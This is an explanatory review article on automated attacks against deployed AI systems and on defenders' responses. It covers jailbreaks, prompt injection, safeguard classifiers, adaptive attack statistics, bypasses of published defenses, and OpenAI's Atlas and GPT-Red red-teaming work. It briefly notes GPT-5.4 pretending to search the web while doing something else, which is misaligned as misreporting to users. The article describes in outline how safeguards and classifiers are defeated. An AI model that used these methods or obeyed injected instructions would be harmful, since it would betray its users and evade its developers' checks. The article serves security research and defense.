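# Automated AI attacks on deployed AI systems and how defenders respond

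## What automated attackers do and why release changes the problem

An automated attacker is an AI system that looks for weaknesses in another AI system. It proposes an attack, observes the result and tries again, without a person directing each step. Developers run these attackers against their own products to find and fix weaknesses, an authorized practice called automated red teaming. Criminals can run them too. The search requires mostly computing time, so it can continue for as long as the target stays in service, often long after the last pre-release test.

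Automated attackers usually target a deployed AI system, which is a model in public or commercial use together with its filters, tools, data connections and monitoring. Each of these parts fails differently.

### The layers of a deployed system

A model's developer trains it on a large body of text and then trains it further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The further training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests with only small changes, so an attacker who finds one doesn't have to search for a new jailbreak for each question.

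Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read a model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Some of those safeguards are relaxed in Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted customers. A classifier that blocks too little lets dangerous answers through, while one that blocks too much keeps honest biologists and security engineers from using the product. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's safeguards to block broadly and accepted that they would stop some harmless work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a system that refused only 0.05% of production traffic. In more than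 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack on it produced answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This test is for universal jailbreaks, so it would not count an attack that got good answers to only three of the eight questions.

Tools and data connections turn a chatbot into an agent, a model that acts through a browser, a file system or a command line. They also expose it to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the system reads make it act against its user's wishes. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a missing boundary between instructions and data. An agent receives both together and can mistake a sentence on a web page for a command. The user is the victim and need not have done anything wrong. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 points out that one poisoned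 page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker does not have to pick out particular users. When an agent has long-term memory, the attack can also be delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which an agent stores hostile content in one session and acts on it in another, perhaps weeks later, so that neither session contains the whole attack.

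Deployed AI systems also depend on ordinary software, such as login systems, code interpreters, and the connectors that link an agent to mail or a database. This software has the usual flaws, and an intruder who exploits one may not need to manipulate the model at all. Chu's examples include a mail connector that leaked messages through blind copies and a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that let a project file run code.

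Production monitoring, which means watching real traffic for signs of attack or misuse, comes last. Its failures tend to go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models through a setting meant only for internal use. The setting switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the flagged exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

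Developers stack safeguards so that the failure of one does limited damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defense in depth. Chu proves that a control that reads only one layer's inputs cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers share no inputs, but the practical advice that each layer needs its own control is sound enough. How much protection the stack adds then depends on whether its safeguards fail separately, and in the contractor case one switch disabled two of them.

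### What an outsider sees and what a developer sees

Someone attacking a commercial product from outside usually has only black-box access. In a review of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a black-box adversary as one who controls user inputs and outside content but cannot alter the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the model's parameters or the infrastructure. The attacker sees an answer, a refusal or an error, and often has to guess which layer produced it. The developer has the weights, classifier scores, account histories and logs, as well as the model's reasoning trace, the working text that many models write before they answer.

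*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial measure of how much a developer's inside view helps, using data from OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations from an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in service. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 with recent private traffic and 2.44 with a public collection of older chats. When the graders could not see reasoning traces, the error for misaligned behavior on the public chats rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. So an outsider can learn a fair amount about everyday misbehavior. The gap is probably wider for attacks, since a developer can see thousands of strangers' failed attempts and an outsider sees only its own.

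Open-weight models remove much of this asymmetry. Anyone can download their parameters, so any attacker can have white-box access, and the developer cannot monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report* put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### The cycle of proposal, observation and revision

An automated attacker runs a loop. An attacking model writes an input and sends it to the target, which replies or acts. A judge, usually another model or a simple program, scores the outcome, and the attacker uses the score to revise its next attempt. Some attackers only keep notes on what has worked, while others update their own weights, so that what they learn carries over to new targets.

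The loop depends on how accurately the judge recognizes a successful attack. Researchers report an attack success rate, which may mean the share of attempts that work or the share of target tasks on which at least one attempt works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack's measured success rate across the 150 cases was 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers then read one model's final responses to that attack and found that 31 of 50 had only restated the request. With a poor judge, attackers waste effort on false successes like these, and defenders spend time fixing them.

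A static test replays a fixed set of attacks against a system. It is easy to run and allows comparison between versions, but developers can train against the known attacks until the test reveals little. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's defenses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports tests of four families of automated attack on Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful aims. A jailbreak counted as confirmed only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed templates produced confirmed jailbreaks in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, and most of those needed only one or two revisions.

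Anthropic's figures for prompt injection show a similar gap. On a static benchmark of 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.6% chance of succeeding against Claude Mythos 5. In Anthropic's adaptive test of browser use, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against the same model when it had no added safeguards. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation does not explain the whole difference. No attempt in the browser test succeeded when the product's strongest safeguards were on.

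Red teaming is older than chatbots. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Xu and colleagues identify a precursor of automated red teaming in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA for programs that find and exploit software flaws on their own. At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The target gave offensive replies to 3.7% of half a million generated questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacker for its successes, raised the rate above 40%, but the questions became much less varied because most followed a single pattern. People still did much of the testing that year, and Anthropic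 released a public set of 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Automated search for jailbreaks followed from 2023, and by August 2026 Mia and colleagues had cataloged 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses. Agents began to serve as attackers in 2025, including one that OpenAI trained to attack its own Atlas browser.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

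If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts on average, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 50,000.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if 1 in 10,000 works | Chance of at least one success if 1 in 1,000 works |
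|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A tester who made 1,000 attempts to exploit the rarer weakness would see no successes nine times out of ten. At 95% confidence, 1,000 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true rate in this example.

Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let *p* vary from one harmful request to the next according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests that yield at least once in *N* attempts is then approximately

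1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The parameter α sets the speed. When it is small, many requests almost never yield and the curve climbs slowly. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that the researchers used to check their method. The average attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time, and the simple formula would have practically every request broken after 100 attempts. The Beta model gives about 74%, and about 89% after 1,000.

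Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was initially less successful than another but had become more successful by the fifteenth attempt. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

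Anthropic's results show the same clustering in practice. In its computer-use test, an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios against Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, and succeeded in 0.54% of attempts. If successes had been independent, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios. It broke only one, where roughly 7.5% of attempts worked. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far more vulnerable, but its results didn't fit independent attempts either. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 figures that attacks on it in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached near certainty by the 30th.

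An attacker that learns from its attempts is more likely to succeed at least once. Improving its odds per attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises its chance over 1,000 attempts from 9.5% to 63.2%, and Perez and colleagues measured a gain of about tenfold from reinforcement learning. Account bans limit the number of attempts. If a developer detects and closes an account after 200 attempts, an attacker with odds of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.0% chance of success. With fifty such accounts the chance rises to 63.2%, so the value of a ban depends mainly on how hard it is to open a new account. Anthropic says its own tests let the attacker optimize against the exact scenarios, whereas real attackers usually do not know the deployment they are targeting and increase their risk of detection with repeated attempts. That risk is a weaker protection against prompt injection, because an attacker may be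 able to plant text on a public web page without an account with the developer.

### What changes after release

A developer may have hours or days to test a finished version before release, while attackers have weeks or months afterward and start soon after launch. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, though Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak.

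The difference in scale between testing and deployment is even larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to forecast the risk at larger scale. In 86% of misuse cases, forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts help a developer decide whether to release a model, but the method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt.

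Williams and colleagues say their own simulation has a similar limit, since a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is again 9.5%.) Simulations can also underestimate more common failures. The team forecast that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one.

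The system also keeps changing after the test ends. Developers update the model and rewrite its system prompt, and customers connect new tools and data. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so editing those instructions can make the product safer or less safe without changing the weights. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more over one model's life than from one model to the next, although prompt updates and other adjustments make the cause hard to isolate. Researchers also publish new attacks, which may work against a system that nobody has tested for them.

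A point-in-time evaluation, which tests one version on one date, cannot cover any of this. Continuous adversarial testing tries to cover it by having defenders keep attacking their own system while it is in use and fix the flaws they find. Whether that is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, or how the resources needed for a successful attack compare with those needed to prevent it. People who study the problem draw three different conclusions. Some think attackers keep the advantage because they need only one weakness and can keep searching after release. Others think developers can find the flaws first, because they can run the same automated search with better information, and then fix them. Still others think some attacks will always succeed, so safety must come from limiting what a compromised system can read, change or send.

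## The case that attackers keep the advantage

The argument that attackers keep the advantage rests on five premises. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to stop every attempt. Models accept ordinary language, so nobody can check every possible input. Software can now automate the search for attacks. As models become more capable, they also become more useful for attacking. And developers have to publish or deploy a defense before anyone attacks it, so attackers can study it and respond. If all five premises hold, a defense can only delay attackers.

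### One success can be enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

A jailbreak can also spread to attackers who did none of the work of finding it, and it can keep working on later models. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every high-risk domain tested.

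An attacker who tries enough requests gets many harmful answers even at a low success rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four types of attack. The most effective attack on each model succeeded for fewer than 9% of the harmful aims.

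How much one successful attack matters depends on the harm. A hidden instruction that makes an agent forward a password needs to work only once, but a single answer about a weapon may not help someone much if they need help with twenty more steps. The premise that attackers need only one success is therefore strongest for prompt injection and universal jailbreaks, and much weaker for a jailbreak that unlocks one answer.

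### No list of inputs to check

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of only 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but no developer could check even the sensible ones. Defenders have to test a sample and hope the protection carries over to the rest.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned its attacks for each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

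Defenses that train a model on known attacks did badly. MetaSecAlign, a model hardened against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the harmful requests in its test, and StruQ, another defense against prompt injection, failed in every case. RPO, an optimized system prompt, failed on 98% of harmful requests. Data Sentinel, which checks incoming text with a secret test, had a reported miss rate near zero, but the team got past it every time.

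The other seven defenses ran on AgentDojo with several models. In the table below, the attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker found at least one working injection. The adaptive attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
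| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

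The Protect AI row leaves out tasks that the filter made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the adaptive attack succeeded in between 47% and 81% of the scenarios. A developer who ran only the static test would have had no reason to add a defense.

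Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. The existing filters already had this problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding either PIGuard or the Protect AI filter cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

These results support the premise well, at least for defenses that depend on a model recognizing or resisting hostile text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

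### Software now runs the search

The Claude tests above needed no human expert once they were running. *Claudini* (2026) also automated the research behind attacks. Its agents wrote algorithms that produce jailbreaks and prompt injections, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

The researchers gave coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 33 published attack methods with their results and a script that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. Each agent wrote a method, tested it and used the result to write the next one. People stepped in only occasionally, once because a Codex agent had started copying from a Claude agent on the same computers.

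One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best agent-written method got 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The improvement was probably not luck, because an earlier run had reached 75% and the agent behind the 80% result couldn't see that run's findings. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the hardened model that Nasr and colleagues also attacked, the best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed those methods on three smaller, unrelated models.

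All of these results are on open models, and the attacks need full access to the target's weights, so they do not show that the same agents could break a commercial product from outside. Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning published methods, and they did much worse without the library. *Claudini* says that its results "do not represent a step change in jailbreak strength." But improving an attack now takes less skilled labor.

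AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that a fully automated attack succeeded against safeguard classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Human red teamers had found only one fully successful attack on one of these systems in more than 3,700 hours of testing.

Human attackers can still succeed where automated attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human contestants on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search broke 69% of them, while the contestants together broke all of them.

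### Better models as attackers and as targets

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether a model could jailbreak other models just by talking to them. The study first appeared in August 2025 and used models from that time. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. After receiving one set of instructions, they planned and carried out their attacks without supervision.

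Each attacker pursued 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Three judge models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if a reply got the top score.

The headline success rate in the 2025 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues is 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not that a typical attack works 97% of the time. Results varied widely by target. Pooled across the four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%. The last figure is imprecise because it reflects only two successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 9.8%.

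The conversations clearly made a difference, because when the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant model gave top-scoring answers to only 4.28% of them. The evidence that reasoning ability made the difference is weaker. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, drew only four top-scoring replies out of 900 when the researchers used it as an attacker. But that is one model, and Qwen3 235B, which does reason, succeeded on just 12.86% of the requests. It often revealed its plans to the target and sometimes confused its own role with the target's.

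Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested the premise much more broadly in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They ran four kinds of automated attack across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, after removing the attacking models' safeguards so that none would refuse to attack. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

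More capable targets were also harder to break, however. For each target, the researchers fitted the curve

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*·*δ*,

where *p* is the share of harmful requests that the attacker breaks. The capability gap, *δ*, is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, after a similar transformation. The constants *a* and *b* differ between targets, partly because some developers do more safety training than others. If attacker and target improve in step, *δ* does not change and neither does the predicted success rate. Once the target is more capable than the attacker, success drops sharply.

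Attackers have the advantage mainly against older systems. A product that stays in service for two years will face attackers using models released long after it. A new leading model usually faces attackers with weaker models, because criminals get models without safeguards mostly from open-weight releases, which trail the leading ones.

Newer models do not always resist attacks better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found a higher success rate against the newest of its three Claude models than against the older two. On the two types of attack that all three faced, attempts succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest. The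 Fable 5.1 tests used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase. Both attacking models were fairly small open-weight models, so being much less capable than the target reduces an attacker's chances but does not eliminate them.

### Who moves last

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A defense that works only while its design is secret fails once someone leaks or guesses that design.

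Nasr and colleagues found in one case that keeping a defense's design secret helped only a little. Their search broke MELON, running on the model Llama 3.3 70B, in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defense and in 95% with full knowledge of its design.

The premise also casts doubt on a defense that Hagendorff and colleagues tried, which added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. With the reminder in place, only five of 900 attacking messages led to a top-scoring answer, but the researchers do not report tuning the attacker to get around it. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which also add text to the prompt, before Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks.

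Still, the attacker moves last only if the defender stops responding. A defense in a published paper stays the same while other researchers find ways to break it, and a developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer of a commercial product, however, can respond to an attack. AISI gave its results to Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and both companies developed countermeasures. Attackers can then respond to such fixes, so the speed of each response matters more than who moved first. DeepSeek could also have responded, but its new model was still vulnerable to a jailbreak that was already public.

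### What the experiments allowed the attacker

None of these attackers had literally unlimited attempts. They did have other advantages that a criminal might lack.

| Test | Target | Access | Attempts | Account bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defenses in research settings | Replies and, in some tests, filter scores, word probabilities or weights | Up to 800 queries per scenario in the search attacks | Not tested |
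| Hagendorff and colleagues | Nine models with a basic system prompt | Replies only | Ten turns per conversation | Not tested |
| *Claudini* | Open-weight models | Full weights | Fixed computing budget | Not applicable |
| *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* | Three Claude models through the standard interface for programs | Replies only | Fixed limits for each method | Not tested |
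| AISI | Deployed classifiers from two companies | Outside access | Hundreds of thousands of queries | Switched off |

Account bans would matter most for AISI's attack. Its researchers say repeated classifier warnings would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. A criminal would need many accounts or a way to trigger fewer warnings.

Account bans would do less against the search attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because successful searches typically needed few queries. The median was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense and 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini it was 58 without a defense and 110 with MELON. A developer that closed accounts after 200 attempts would act too late in most of these cases. An attacker might also be able to practice a prompt injection on a private copy of the agent before attacking anyone else's.

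More attempts help only up to a point. Nasr and colleagues found that their searches usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They believe a larger budget, perhaps with several searches running in parallel, would also break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios, but they did not test this. In the tests on Claude models, revisions after the first two also added little. An attacker who is stuck may need a new method more than additional attempts.

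The attacker's access matters too. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking, which a commercial product would normally hide. They also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. That is a sensible way to test a security claim, but it leaves the effort a real attack would take largely unmeasured.

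The choice of defenses also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defenses they tested, but this does not show that every defense can be broken. They left out designs in which an agent settles on its steps before it reads any untrusted content, because their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs, however, suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful.

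### When breaking a defense costs too much

Even if every defense can be broken, attackers could still lose, because an attack is worth making only when a criminal expects to gain more from a jailbreak than they have to spend to find it. That cost is always finite if every defense can be broken, but it could be $300 or $30 million.

Some systems now take longer to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the more resistant one. Whether that is enough to stop attackers depends on how long the earlier jailbreak took. A 40-fold increase would turn an hour into a working week, which a serious criminal group could easily spend, but it would turn a month into more than three years.

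*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Strong safeguards therefore seem possible, but someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the model that is cheapest to break. One developer's safeguards give the public little protection as long as an equally capable model is easy to break. They do protect the developer's own customers against prompt injection, because the attacker has to beat whichever system the victim uses.

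Sharing jailbreaks weakens the argument that defenders gain by making them more expensive to find. If a jailbreak costs *C* to find and *n* people use it, the cost per person is *C*/*n*, so sharing it among forty people offsets a fortyfold increase in cost. Fixing jailbreaks quickly limits this effect, because a jailbreak that works for two days reaches fewer people than one that works for a year.

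Automation also makes an attack much easier to repeat than to build. AISI's attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help, but running it cost a few hundred dollars per target. Few criminals could build such a tool today. One who had it could run it again after every update that did not block the method itself, and each new break would take much less effort than the first.

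The pessimistic conclusion therefore needs a sixth premise, that attackers can find the next weakness with fewer resources than developers need to find and fix it. The experiments above measure how often attacks succeed and sometimes the resources they use, but none measures what developers would have needed to find and fix the same weaknesses first.

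## The case that developers can find the flaws first

Developers can run the same automated search as attackers, and they can start before release. A weakness they fix before anyone exploits it never harms a user, however many attempts attackers make later. People who take this view expect some flaws to remain, but they think a well-equipped developer can find and fix weaknesses first often enough to make successful attacks rare and expensive.

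OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists three advantages the company has over outsiders: full access to its own models, a deep understanding of its defenses, and computing power. OpenAI expects the gains to compound, because it trains the next model on each attack it discovers, and each better model can serve as a better attacker. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries."

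A simple model shows what a head start is worth. Suppose a developer finds any given weakness at a constant rate *d*, attackers find it at rate *a*, and a fix takes time *τ*. The chance that the fix arrives before the attackers do is

[*d* / (*d* + *a*)] · e^(−*aτ*).

If the developer takes one month on average to find a weakness and attackers take ten, attackers would find 9% of weaknesses before they were fixed, even if repairs were instant. That share would rise to 18% if repairs took one month and 33% if they took three. A tenfold lead in discovery therefore prevents most attacks, but it leaves plenty of openings for an attacker who needs only one, and slow repairs remove much of its benefit. OpenAI's account of Atlas includes neither the discovery rates nor the repair time.

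### What each advantage is worth

Full access lets a developer use attacks that outsiders cannot. For example, the developer of a closed model could run the attacks from *Claudini* directly on it. Access matters much less when a weakness is easy to find without it, as in many of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues broke. It gives developers no advantage with open-weight models.

A developer can test each layer of its defenses alone by switching off the others, so that a strong filter doesn't hide a weak model. An outsider has to get past every layer at once. But a developer's knowledge is mostly limited to its own product. A company that connects an agent to its mail server and customer database may understand that setup better than the model's developer does, and so may an intruder who has studied the company.

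Computing power lets developers test more routes of attack. Defenders need that breadth more than attackers do, because they have to cover email, calendars, web pages and code, while an attacker can pick whichever is weakest. Computing power gives developers less of an advantage where attacks are cheap. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) estimated that an attacker could build a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. A developer with a thousand times that budget has no advantage on that particular attack unless it also fixes the weakness.

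### The automated attacker for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often while logged in to the user's accounts. An email, a shared document or a forum post can carry a prompt injection, and a hijacked agent could do most of what the user could do in the browser.

OpenAI built its automated attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for hijacking this agent. It chose this approach partly because attacks often succeed only after many steps. A harmful task such as a bank transfer can take an agent that long, and the attacker may get feedback on whether it worked only at the end.

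The attacker can test a draft in a simulator before submitting a final version. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would behave if it came across the planted text, and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, often several times.

OpenAI does not show those reasoning traces to outside users. An outside attacker might see that Atlas ignored a planted instruction, but not whether it recognized the trick or missed the text. Defenders need to know which happened, because an agent that only missed the text still needs fixing. OpenAI argues that the traces make it more likely to find flaws before outside attackers do. That is plausible, but the company published no comparison of attackers with and without the traces, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

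According to OpenAI, the trained attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

### One finding, from discovery to release

OpenAI illustrated the process with a demonstration in which an attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and took its instructions as genuine. It sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation and never wrote the out-of-office reply. The user had done nothing careless. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* describes the scenario as hypothetical, and OpenAI did not report that it had happened to a customer.

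When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. This retraining produced a new version of the model for Atlas.

Engineers can also learn from records of successful attacks what failed outside the model. OpenAI says it uses them to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. It strengthened some of these safeguards in the same update but did not specify which. OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email, but OpenAI did not explain whether that step was active in the resignation letter demonstration.

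By the time OpenAI published its account on December 22, 2025, the retrained model had reached all Atlas users. A developer that runs the model itself can replace it for everyone without waiting for users to install anything. OpenAI can also feed attacks it observes in real traffic into the same process, so a successful attack may help train the next defense.

The account documents a working process for finding and repairing flaws, but it gives no success rate from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much safer Atlas became.

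### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker and provided some of the missing numbers. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, mainly against prompt injection. In the technical paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training the attacker took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. They call it the largest published run of its kind devoted to safety.

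GPT-Red learned through self-play, competing against a group of defending models that were also learning. In each round, a defender got a normal task, such as searching files or reading mail, and GPT-Red could alter a limited piece of the outside content the defender would read. GPT-Red earned a reward if its attack succeeded, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Automated checks rejected attacks that changed something a real outsider could not reach. As defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to look for another.

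In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, and more computing alone did not guarantee a wider search. Training it against many defenders kept it searching for weaknesses specific to each one, and attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

Wallace and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training a smaller model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could rehearse, and an attacker that kept learning. Training against the learning attacker produced the fastest gains and the best final resistance on tests not used in training. This is better evidence that the method works than the improvement from one GPT release to the next, because releases differ in many other ways.

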